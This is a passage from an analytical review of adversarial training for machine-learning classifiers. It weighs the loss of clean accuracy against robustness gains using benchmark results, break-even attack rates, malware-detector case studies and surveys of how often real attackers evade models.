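The bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues built adversarial examples designed not to carry over to the copies, then applied the random flips, crops and colour changes used in training. About 86% of these examples went back to the correct label, compared with under 5% of ordinary PGD examples. Adversarially trained models resisted the bugs well. Removing these blind spots should not reduce clean accuracy, since they carry no information about the correct label. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about brittle features, only protection against those features would have to reduce accuracy.

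### Is the loss inevitable?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that robustness doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy, at least for images. They found that even the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 54 brightness steps, out of 255, in at least one pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 steps can't turn one of these images into the other.

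If classes are that far apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by assigning each image to the class that contains the nearest image. An attacked image is at most 8 steps from its original and at least 46 from any image of another class, so its assigned class doesn't change. This argument doesn't apply to the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, because its two classes overlap.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to find it. Building it would require every cat picture that could turn up, and a training set contains only a few thousand. Yang and colleagues accept this limit and point out that images from different classes might be closer together in unlimited data, though such pairs must be rare if none appears among the test images.

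Their experiments suggest that hardened models have trouble with new images in particular. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 99.84% of the training images, and 93.45% when those images were attacked. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, dropout raised clean accuracy under one robust training method from 92.39% to 95.19%, compared with 96.66% for the standard model with dropout.

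Experiments by Tsipras and colleagues suggest that more data may not eliminate the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. When they trained on small samples, particularly of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, presumably because the attacked images served as extra training examples. The benefit shrank with larger samples, and eventually the adversarially trained models became less accurate on clean images than standard ones. Standard models also improve with more data, so adversarially trained models catch up only if they improve more.

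### What has reduced the loss

Adding synthetic images to the training set has done the most to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 can produce an unlimited number of them. The RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 include three models that share the WideResNet-70-16 architecture but were trained with different amounts of synthetic data.

| Synthetic images added | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 robust accuracy |
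|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Clean and robust accuracy rise together, which is evidence against the view that one must come at the expense of the other. Compared with the best standard CIFAR-10 model, which has 99.50% clean accuracy, the break-even attack rate with equal costs falls from about 20% to 8%. But the three models come from papers published in 2020, 2021 and 2023, so the training methods improved as well. Accuracy also depends on more than the number of images. A 2021 model with the same architecture and 100 million synthetic images has only 88.74% clean accuracy, well below the later model with 50 million.

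The top model on the list used 300 million images and a larger network, but it gained only 0.43 points of clean accuracy over the 50-million-image model and still trails the best standard one. So Yang and colleagues seem to be right about a large part of the original loss, which came from too little data. It is not clear whether the rest comes from brittle features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, or from a remaining flaw in the training.

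Another approach is to change the training objective, which normally counts only attacked inputs. TRADES, a method from 2019, keeps the loss on ordinary inputs and adds a penalty:

loss on the ordinary input + β × change in the model's output when the attacker alters the input

The developer sets β, where zero gives ordinary training and larger values make the model more stable under attack. Yang and colleagues tried values of 1, 3 and 6. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 43.66% to 48.58% and lowered clean accuracy only from 84.96% to 84.46%. On a subset of ImageNet, raising β from 1 to 3 increased robust accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Raising it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.8 points without improving robust accuracy.

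Changing β in TRADES allows some adjustment, but all three CIFAR-10 models are about 9 points less accurate than Yang and colleagues' standard model, which reaches 93.81%. The adjustment is mostly a choice among adversarially trained models, and it doesn't gradually recover the standard model's accuracy.

Mixing a standard and a hardened classifier comes closer to that. The two ensembles near the top of the CIFAR-10 list each combine the outputs of a standard network and a hardened WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images. One has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, which is about 2 points more clean accuracy and 1 point less robust accuracy than such a hardened network has alone.

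The effect is larger on CIFAR-100, where there is more clean accuracy to recover. The mixture has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, while the hardened network alone has 75.22% and 42.66%. If all errors are equally harmful, the hardened network would be better only if attacks made up more than 90% of inputs. A second ensemble raises clean accuracy further, to 85.21%, but lowers robust accuracy to 38.72%. The drawback is that the developer has to run two networks on every input, one of them very large.

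Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to how adversarial training labels images. It puts ordinary and attacked cats in one class, which they argue makes the boundary between cats and dogs needlessly complicated. They instead give the attacked images of each category their own class, so the network learns 20 classes on CIFAR-10. In use, the network's "attacked cat" predictions count as "cat".

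The resulting model has 95.01% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.43% for the same network with ordinary training and 85.10% with ordinary adversarial training. It loses no clean accuracy on SVHN (96.86% against 96.85%) and about 4 points on CIFAR-100. But it is less robust than a model with ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, its CIFAR-10 accuracy is 40.08%, compared with 51.52%.

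This trade is a good one if errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful. The split-class model then breaks even with the standard model at an attack rate of about 1%, and ordinary adversarial training overtakes the split-class model only when attacks make up 46% of inputs. If an error on an attacked input is 100 times as harmful as one on a clean input, the 46% threshold falls to under 1%, and ordinary adversarial training looks better in quite a few settings.

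When Levi and Kontorovich halved the usual weight on the attacked classes during training, their model reached 95.70% clean and 34.56% robust accuracy, beating their standard model on both. Taken at face value, this means a developer could gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. But their standard model is well short of the 99.50% clean accuracy that the best ones reach, and the robustness may not hold up. Their main model's robust accuracy was 54.61% under PGD and 14.5 points lower under AutoAttack, whereas an ordinary adversarially trained model lost about 3 points. They think this is because the extra classes consist of PGD attacks, in which case an attacker using a different method would be more likely to succeed. The model is also not on the RobustBench list of April 2026.

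Researchers still trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy on the leading models. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last stage of several hardened networks with one that compares an image's features to a typical example of each class. On the leading CIFAR-10 model, this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% in the paper's tests and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful, the change is worthwhile only if at least 44% of inputs are attacks.

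### Losses that an average hides

All the figures so far pool every class. Yang and colleagues warn that this can hide a loss in a class with few images. A road-sign classifier that loses half a point of overall accuracy may have lost nothing on most signs but 50 points on one sign that makes up 1% of the images.

*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes one study that found uneven accuracy and robustness across classes in adversarially trained models, and another that found adversarial training can create severe disparities between groups of data. The first study also found that giving the weaker classes more weight during training made the model worse overall.

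The break-even calculation should then treat the cost of the lost accuracy as a sum over classes. Each class contributes its share of the inputs, times the accuracy it loses, times the cost of an error in that class. If misreading a stop sign costs 50 times as much as misreading any other sign, losing half a point of overall accuracy entirely on stop signs does as much harm as losing 25 points spread over the other signs. The overall ΔA doesn't show which classes lost accuracy, but a developer can easily find out by comparing the two models' errors class by class on the same test set.

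### A loss in electricity forecasting

Outside image classification, adversarial training harms clean performance in other ways, such as making language models refuse harmless requests or increasing a forecasting model's average error. In *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, Xu and Teng (2023) trained a small neural network to predict a city's electricity demand from the weather and the time. Their attacker blocks some readings, such as temperature or humidity, without altering any, and the operator has to fill in a zero or an average.

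Adversarial training generally cut the distortion from such attacks by more than half. On ordinary days, the average forecast error rose from 6.07% of actual demand to 6.88% or 6.95%, depending on how the operator filled the gaps during training. Xu and Teng describe this as an increase of about 1%, meaning one percentage point, but the error is 13% to 14% larger than before, and the increase affects every forecast the operator makes. Here ΔA isn't a count of extra mistakes, so the operator would have to price the extra error directly, for example by the cost of the reserve power it requires.

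### The computing bill

Adversarial training also takes more computing time, and in the forecasting case it took a lot for such a small network. Finding the worst combination of blocked readings for all 32,000 examples took half an hour per pass through the data, which comes to 75 hours over the 150 passes Xu and Teng used for training. Running the searches in parallel cut this to 1.7 minutes per pass, or a little over four hours in total.

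Methods that reduce the loss of clean accuracy differ a lot in how much computation they add. Levi and Kontorovich report that splitting the classes takes at most 2% to 3% longer than TRADES. For ImageNet, Wang fine-tuned only the final stage, on 10,000 images, because generating attacks for the full dataset required too much computation.

Using less time to generate attacks during training lowers accuracy somewhat. On RobustBench's list, the model that Shafahi and colleagues trained with their fast method has 86.11% clean and 41.47% robust accuracy, about 1.0 and 2.6 points lower than the model from Mądry and colleagues with the same architecture. That is a small loss for a sevenfold reduction in training time.

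The synthetic images account for most of the expense. The leading model used 300 million, which is 6,000 times the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and a small network can't make full use of them. In one study on the list, training with 100 million synthetic images gave the small network PreActResNet-18 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy, while the larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 88.74% and 66.10%.

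Someone with a modest budget should therefore not expect to match the leading model's figures. The mid-sized WideResNet-28-10, trained with one million synthetic images, is listed at 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy. That clean accuracy is 8.67 points below Bunzel's baseline of 96.00% for the same architecture after ordinary training. If the standard model fails on every attacked image and all errors are equally bad, the adversarially trained model makes fewer errors overall once more than about 12.5% of images are attacked. The threshold is 7.3% when the leading model is compared with the best standard one.

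## Does adversarial training stop the attacks that are expected?

The estimates of ΔR, the gain in robust accuracy from adversarial training, have so far come from benchmarks, which mostly measure one kind of attack. On RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, it is a white-box attack with a pixel budget of 8. But the break-even rule requires the average gain across the attacks a developer expects, weighted by their likely proportions.

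Suppose half of the attacks on an image classifier are small pixel changes and the other half are stickers on the photographed object. If the leading model gains its 73.71 points on the pixel changes and nothing on the stickers, its ΔR falls to 36.9 points. Compared with the 99.50% baseline at equal costs, its break-even attack rate rises from 7.3% to 13.6%.

### Attacks that differ from those used in training

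How well adversarial training works depends even on the size of the attack. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and attacked every version with twenty-step PGD at each of those budgets. At each budget, the version trained on it had the highest accuracy or came within a fraction of a point of the highest. The table compares the hardened versions with the standard one, which has 95.09% clean accuracy, and gives the attack rate at which each hardened version breaks even with it, assuming all errors are equally bad.

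| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Break-even, attacker's budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.09% | 6.5% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 91.11% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 88.51% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 9.1% | 15.2% |
| 8 | 84.07% | 33.0% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 20.4% |

The model trained with a budget of 8 breaks even at 14% if attackers use a budget of 2, but at 33% if they use a budget of 1. Adversarial training helps less against very small changes because the standard model withstands many of them. The standard model classifies 57.86% of images correctly at a budget of 1, 8.94% at 2 and none at 8.

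Hou and Liu propose a single network that takes the expected budget as an extra input. With that input fixed at 8, they report 87.44% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy at a budget of 8. The break-even rate is then 14.5%, which is better than the 20.4% for ordinary adversarial training. They also report 93.85% clean accuracy at a different setting. Combining that with the same robust accuracy would lower the break-even rate to 2.7%, but the operator would have to know which images are attacked in order to switch settings.

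Protection also depends on training strength in text classifiers, but it is much weaker overall. Hou and Liu trained a news classifier against TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms, and varied how far a replacement could stray from the original. Under the loosest limit, the standard model classified 7.9% of articles correctly. Models trained on mild replacements got 7.0% and 8.2%, essentially no improvement. Even the model trained on the loosest replacements, which matched the attack exactly, got only 23.3%. It lost 1.1 points of clean accuracy, which gives a break-even rate of 6.7%.

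*IPG* (2025), a paper on training against patch attacks, contrasts changes spread over a whole image with a small patch that the attacker can attach anywhere. The pixels inside the patch can change by any amount, so training with a pixel budget of 8 offers no assurance against patches.

Some protection carries over between kinds of change. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) tested 36 vision models on six kinds of change that an attacker can make without knowledge of the model, including noise, masks and shifts in style. Adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50, a common network, with structural changes but not with changes in colour. However, *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, reports that adversarially trained models are effective only against the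 kinds of attack they trained on.

A developer of a malware detector may need a lot of computing time to train on the expected attack. PGD alters the numbers a detector computes from a file, and often no working program would produce the altered numbers. Realistic attacks edit the file itself, which takes longer. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports 45.3 seconds per example for a realistic malware attack and 0.002 seconds for PGD. At those speeds, generating 10,000 examples on one machine takes more than five days with the realistic attack and 20 seconds with PGD.

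Dyrmishi and colleagues then tested whether training on unrealistic but easily generated examples protected models against realistic attacks. It did for a detector of botnet traffic (the network activity of hijacked computers). For text and malware it brought little or no benefit, however many examples the researchers added. The unrealistic examples worked when they moved inputs in the same direction as the realistic ones and about as far. In the malware case they moved inputs in other directions and not nearly far enough.

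Training on realistic edits works better. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) hardened Android malware detectors against an attack that copies pieces of code from harmless apps into malware, which kept the success rate of two white-box attacks below 17%. But the protection shrank as the attacker gained kinds of edits not used in training, and malware authors can keep looking for new ones.

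### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

A developer who trains against the wrong attack usually loses some clean accuracy and gains little protection. Adversarial training can also reduce robust accuracy, even against the exact attack used in training. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang proved this for linear classifiers and then found it in image networks.

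The result concerns attacks on the part of the input that defines the class, such as a black square over a cat's face. These attacks remove some of the evidence but never enough to change the right answer. The problem arises when there are also few training examples.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose there are 20 training examples and each input has 10,000 features. The first feature is +6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the rest are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can move the first feature by 4 towards zero, to +2 or −2, so its sign still identifies the class.

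With so many noise features and so few examples, some combination of the noise separates the two classes in the training data by chance, typically putting them about 22 on either side of zero. Training maximizes the gap between the classes, so it weights the real feature and the noise combination in proportion to how far each separates the examples, a ratio of 6 to 22. In adversarial training, the attack shrinks the real feature, so the ratio is 2 to 22.

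On new inputs, the lucky combination is noise with a standard deviation of 1. For the standard classifier, an ordinary input contributes 6 × 6 = 36 in the right direction, against noise with a standard deviation of about 22, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of the time. Under attack, the contribution drops to 6 × 2 = 12 and the error rate rises to about 30%. For the hardened classifier, the contribution is 12 on ordinary inputs and 4 under attack, with error rates of about 30% and 43%. Hardening increases errors on both kinds of input, so it isn't worthwhile at any attack rate.

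Clarysse and colleagues explain this by splitting robust error into inputs the model gets wrong anyway and inputs on which an attack changes its answer. In the example, adversarial training reduces the share of inputs on which an attacker can change the answer from 29% to about 24%. But this is partly because the classifier gives less weight to the only feature that matters, and the extra errors it makes without an attack outweigh the gain.

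The theorem requires fewer training examples than features. In the image experiments, the harm also disappeared as the data grew. When the attacker could brighten or darken a bird in a photograph, adversarial training lowered robust accuracy with fewer than about 200 training images and raised it with more. With motion blur, it hurt with 20 images and helped with 50. On CIFAR-10, with black squares of two by two pixels, it also hurt on small subsets and helped on larger ones. Searching harder for the most damaging square during training increased the harm on the small subsets, contrary to the usual advice. This harm is a concern for someone adapting a network to a few dozen photographs of a rare product defect, but it is weak evidence against pixel-budget training on a full-sized dataset.

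Milder failures are common. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on 240 image classifiers trained on three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. Most of the attacks were crafted on other models, as they would be by an attacker without access to the target. In 20.53% of the comparisons, the adversarially trained model was easier to fool than the baseline.

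In 72.53% of these failures, the attack had fooled the baseline less than 20% of the time. The measure is also relative, so an increase in the attacker's success from 4% to 5.4% counts as a 35% deterioration, about the average for the failures. Hardening seldom made models more vulnerable to the strongest attacks.

Marchiori and colleagues mixed only 20% attacked images into the training data, and eight of their nine methods barely changed clean performance. When ΔA is near zero, whether to use adversarial training depends on the sign of ΔR. Their results support it if strong attacks are likely, but are less clear for weak ones.

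### When the standard model holds up better than its score of zero

The break-even rates for CIFAR-10 assumed that a standard model gets every attacked image wrong, which is about right for a white-box attacker. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who can't query the target model and has only one attempt. This attacker trains a substitute model on data and classes that may only partly match the target's, runs PGD on it for up to 1,000 steps, and sends the resulting images to the target.

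Raff and colleagues summarise the outcome as a success rate of 33% or lower, compared with 100% for a white-box attacker. "About a third" is safer, because Richards and colleagues, whose paper Raff co-wrote, report 35% for one combination on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They define success as the number of percentage points of accuracy the target loses. An attack that cuts a model's accuracy from 70% to 35% therefore has a 35% success rate, even though it changed half of the model's correct answers, so "a third" can understate what the attacker achieves.

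Suppose an attack cuts the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 33 points, from 99.50% to 66.5%. The leading hardened model should score between 73.71%, its white-box accuracy, and about 93.68%, its clean accuracy. Hardening then gains 7.2 to 27.2 points, and the break-even attack rate rises from 7.3% to between 18% and 45%. A rate near 18% seems more likely, because images crafted on an ordinary copy barely affected Mądry and colleagues' hardened model. With a cost ratio of 100, the 18% becomes 0.21%, compared with 0.08% for a white-box attacker. All these figures assume that a result from other image sets and a much larger perturbation budget carries over to CIFAR-10.

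An attacker who crafts attacks on a copy of the model can make them more likely to succeed by adversarially training the copy. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 image models and found that attacks crafted on adversarially trained models fool other models more often than attacks crafted on ordinary models. Mądry and colleagues had earlier seen the same with their own adversarially trained model.

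This may also explain an odd result in Richards and colleagues' paper. Hardened targets were up to 5.9 points less accurate under attack than standard ones, with the worst results when the attacker and the target shared few classes. Richards and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training can hurt the defender. But they also hardened the attacker's copy, which a developer doesn't control, so some of the loss may come from a better attack.

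Attackers who can query the target also succeed much more than a third of the time. McFadden and colleagues' attack uses only whether the detector labels a file malicious, yet it evaded seven Android detectors 78.8% of the time on average. Richards and colleagues' low figure applies to systems that outsiders can't query. Their example is a hospital program that judges pain from faces, which a patient seeking drugs might try to fool.

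Physical attacks also lose strength when patches are printed and placed in a real scene. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes tests of patches on two object detectors. On one of them, YOLOv3, digitally inserted patches lowered average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55. The same patches lowered it only to 0.88 when printed and placed in the scene, a loss of about four-fifths of the effect. An attacker who tested printed patches before using them would presumably do better.

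Malware authors also face a limit, because the altered program must still work. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a given program has a restricted set of working variants, so a detector may catch all of them, and no attack is guaranteed to escape. But McFadden and colleagues' 78.8% suggests that standard detectors usually miss at least one.

### Choosing what to train against

A developer can use the threat model to choose the perturbation set and the budget. For example, an app store might run a machine-learning detector on every Android app before publishing it. A malware author can submit an app and see whether the store accepts it, but never sees the detector's score.

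1. List the edits the attacker can make and what they cost. Copying code from harmless apps is cheap, and because it only adds features, the malware still works. Removing features often breaks it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) makes a similar distinction for program files in general: ready-made tools can add sections to a file, but removing an imported function takes the source code, which someone who rents malware may not have. The store should therefore start with added code.

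2. Drop the edits that would fail in practice. McFadden and colleagues use four conditions. The attacker must be able to make the edit, the malware must still do its damage, the app must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the edit must survive any processing before the detector sees the file. Code that the store strips out before analysis, for example, fails the last condition.

3. Search these edits with the strongest attack available. The store has the detector's weights, so it can train against a white-box attacker even if it expects only black-box ones. The choice of search matters. Detectors that McFadden and colleagues hardened with an older attack, using the same set of edits, were over five times more vulnerable to the new attack than detectors hardened with the new one.

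4. Train models with several budgets and compare them at the expected attack rate. Here the budget is the amount of added code. It need not match the attacker's. Take Hou and Liu's image models and an attacker with a budget of 8. With equal costs, the standard model is best until attacks make up 8.9% of inputs. The models trained with budgets of 1, 2 and 4 are then best in turn, and the one trained with 8 is best only above 40%. With a cost ratio of 10, the standard model is best below 1.0% and the budget of 8 above 6.4%.

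5. Measure ΔR with the attack the store expects and work out how much clean accuracy it can afford to lose. McFadden and colleagues' black-box attack succeeded 78.8% of the time against standard detectors, and hardening held white-box attacks below 17%. If both figures applied to the store's detector, hardening would gain at least 62 points. Suppose one app in 1,000 is disguised malware and missing it costs ten times as much as an ordinary error. Hardening then pays if clean accuracy falls by less than about 0.6 points. With a cost ratio of 100, the store could accept a loss of 6 points.

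6. Keep some kinds of edits out of training and test the detector on them. If the gain against these edits were only 30 points, the acceptable loss at a cost ratio of 10 would shrink to 0.3 points. The store should repeat the test whenever it updates the detector. McFadden and colleagues found that retraining a hardened detector on newly labelled apps restored the accuracy it had lost as apps changed, but weakened its robustness. It kept both only when they adapted the retraining to preserve robustness.

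## How likely is an attack?

The app store in the last example knew that one app in 1,000 was disguised malware. Few developers know their attack rate. Raff and colleagues assume a rate of 1% in their worked example. This number matters because halving the attack rate halves the benefit of hardening but barely changes the number of extra errors it causes on clean inputs.

### What makes a model a target

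A deployed model attracts attacks when someone gains from its mistakes, can send it inputs and has no easier way to get the same result. Raff and colleagues expect the most trouble for banks, where a successful attack pays well, for governments, whose adversaries include other states, and for companies whose models end up inside their customers' products. They think attackers are less likely to bother with a model that a firm uses internally and customers never interact with.

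Many developers doubt that anyone would gain from fooling their model. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners, mainly from European start-ups, for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022). Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. One, who worked in healthcare, could not see who would benefit from an attack.

It is easier to establish whether outsiders can access a model than whether they have a motive to attack it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can do with their models. About 48% said outsiders can't send the model inputs, and 40% said they can. Only 4.1% reported the conditions for a white-box evasion attack, in which an outsider can both obtain the model and send it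 inputs. The share rises to 34.6% if the outsider doesn't need to have the model.

An attack's success also depends on how many inputs the attacker can submit. About 16% of respondents allow outsiders fewer than 100 inputs, 13% allow a larger but limited number, and 16% set no limit. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with eleven published black-box attacks. Eight of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and only two need fewer than 100. So most of these attacks would fail against a sizeable share of the models that outsiders can reach.

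These figures probably understate access in some industries, because they leave out employees and clients. A bank's customers send transactions to its fraud detector every day, yet someone at the bank could truthfully answer that no third party has access.

The last condition, that the attacker has no easier way to get the same result, rules out some of the most frightening scenarios. Researchers have shown that small changes to a medical scan can make a model falsely detect cancer or miss it. Raff and colleagues point out that the attacker would first have to reach the scan and alter it unnoticed. A person with that much access could do the same harm with much less effort by editing the patient's record.

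This argument is convincing for an intruder, but less so for someone who submits the scans, such as a clinic that bills an insurer whose model checks whether the treatment was necessary. Even the clinic could cheat more easily by sending another patient's scan. That image is genuine, so adversarial training wouldn't help the insurer.

Raff and colleagues make the same argument about malware. Criminals can buy or download packers, tools that scramble a program's contents until it runs, and these get malware past antivirus products without any machine learning. This example is weaker than the one about scans, where the attacker edits the medical record and never touches the model, which lowers the attack rate. A file packed to get past a detector is itself an adversarial example and still goes to the model, so the attack rate stays the same. Packing may instead reduce the protection that adversarial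 training gives, since a detector hardened against appended text may do no better than a standard one on packed files.

### What practitioners report

Surveys of practitioners suggest that evasion attacks are a minor concern next to ordinary security problems. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, including ten cybersecurity firms, five healthcare organisations and four government bodies. They asked each organisation to pick the attack on machine learning that would hurt it most. Ten picked poisoning and six picked theft of the model. Two picked adversarial examples, and nobody picked adversarial examples in the physical world. (The printed counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

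Only six of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst thought that attacks on machine learning seemed "futuristic" compared with targeted phishing emails and malware. But the question was about damage rather than frequency, and only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject. Kumar and colleagues also note that the organisations had no cars or drones, which may be why physical attacks didn't worry them.

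A larger survey asked directly about incidents. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 practitioners, of whom 24, or 17.3%, had seen someone circumvent an AI system at work. When they described what had happened, most of the cases turned out to be something else:

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
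| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attack unrelated to machine learning, such as hijacked computers mining cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion reports came from people who worked on self-driving vehicles, where image recognition errors had led to dangerous routes. Both doubted that anybody had caused the errors on purpose. The third report, in which job seekers flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked, is the only clear case among 139 people.

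One in 139 is a share of people, so it can't serve as the attack rate in the rule, which is a share of inputs. A respondent whose spam filter faces thousands of disguised messages a day counts once, as does one who has seen a single incident. Eight of the 24 had seen more than four circumventions, and the survey doesn't show how many more.

About 17% of respondents thought an attack in the next twelve months was likely or very likely, and half thought it was unlikely or very unlikely. Those who considered evasion irrelevant mostly said that an attacker couldn't access the inputs (11 replies), that their application wasn't suited to the attack (10) or that nobody would have a motive (7).

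The most recent comparison of industry and academia, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), gives little evidence of how often attacks happen. Its survey covered 12 professionals. Five had met security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, such as poor protection of private data, but these were not necessarily attacks. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five expected an attacker to poison the training data and two expected altered inputs.

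Kakkad and colleagues also found that professionals with a background in security worried more about attacks on machine learning, while those with a background in machine learning did not. Their study had only twelve participants, but the finding agrees with the larger survey, in which respondents who knew more about such attacks were more concerned, and those at IT security companies considered evasion more relevant than others did. People who know more about security may see a risk that their colleagues miss, or security companies may face more attackers. Either way, the estimate a manager gets will depend on whom they ask.

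### Attacks outside the laboratory

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) state their main finding in their title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The paper, written by researchers and practitioners, includes case studies from large companies. One covers phishing pages, the imitation login pages that criminals use to steal passwords, and the team published screenshots of 100 pages that they describe as evasive. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao, Apruzzese and colleagues, also treats analyses of real phishing pages as evidence that criminals evade machine-learning detectors.

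Evasion does happen, but Apruzzese and colleagues could not find an attacker who computed gradients to do it, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

That still seems to be the view among people who study network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and co-authors for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. Intruders don't have the detector's weights, and its operators don't let outsiders query it. The most practical attacks change the traffic without any knowledge of the model or queries to it. The lack of evidence supports the paper's own argument that expensive defences aren't worthwhile in this field, and the paper reports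 no new search for incidents.

An attacker can carry out a similar attack without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) outlines how this might work. The attacker makes random changes to a file, keeps the one that brings the detector closest to a mistake, and repeats the process from there. Gradients mainly help the attacker choose which changes to try, so the attack rate doesn't depend on whether criminals know how to use them. Adversarial training can still help against attackers who don't use gradients, because the defender can use gradients to find the changes that those attackers would find by trial and error.

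Other reports describe similar manual work. A cybersecurity specialist told Bieringer and colleagues about "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud", who exploited gaps in AI systems and had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. One of the 139 respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues had watched users post different comments to learn which ones set off the abuse and spam filters, then share the results with each other.

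Raff and colleagues looked for real attacks on models. They began with the case studies in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE, and added some well-known academic attacks whose authors had called them practical. This gave them eight cases.

| Case | Who did it | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| "Good strings" appended to malware to fool Cylance | Security researchers | Taking the product apart and copying text |
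| Copying a machine-translation service | Academics | Training a model on the service's answers |
| Exposed data and code of a face-recognition company | No known attacker | A badly configured server |
| Printed pattern on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academics | A pattern computed for the purpose |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Security researchers | Training a model to imitate the filter |
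| Chinese tax-invoice fraud | Criminals | Stolen photos and deepfake video |
| Google's search results copied by Bing | Microsoft, according to Google | Tracking what people searched for |
| Sound that defeats voice verification | Academics | A sound computed for the purpose |

Five of the eight attacks required machine learning, and researchers carried out four of those five. Criminals carried out the fifth, the tax fraud. They turned photos of other people into moving faces that passed a government face check, sent invoices under the stolen identities, and made $77 million.

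That is a large reward for fooling a model, and the criminals used machine learning to get it. But adversarial training against small pixel changes would probably not have stopped them. The video showed the face the system was checking for, so an adversarially trained model would presumably have accepted it too. Raff and colleagues discuss the case and recommend a different way to check identity.

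The "good strings" case suggests the opposite. Finding and appending the strings took no machine learning, and researchers had described a similar "good word" attack on spam filters in 2005. Yet Raff and colleagues consider robust models one of the few workable remedies, because antivirus companies sell to home users and anyone can buy a copy and take it apart. They also see a need for robust models after a break-in, when an attacker may have stolen the model or its data.

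The eight cases can't show how common attacks are, because Raff and colleagues left out incidents that relied on human effort alone, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. That filter makes sense for a study of machine-learning attacks, but it excludes the manual tricks that criminals seem to prefer.

### The risk table

Raff and colleagues also estimated how likely each kind of attack is for an average company. They include a grey-box attacker, between the black-box and white-box ones, who knows some details of the model and has limited access to it. They consider inversion as well as evasion and poisoning. In an inversion attack, the attacker extracts the training data or copies the model.

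| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | About 0, unrealistic | About 0, unrealistic | About 0, impractical |
| Inversion and model stealing | Low, solvable | Low, solvable | About 0, impractical |
| Evasion | Low, realistic | Medium, realistic | About 0, impractical |

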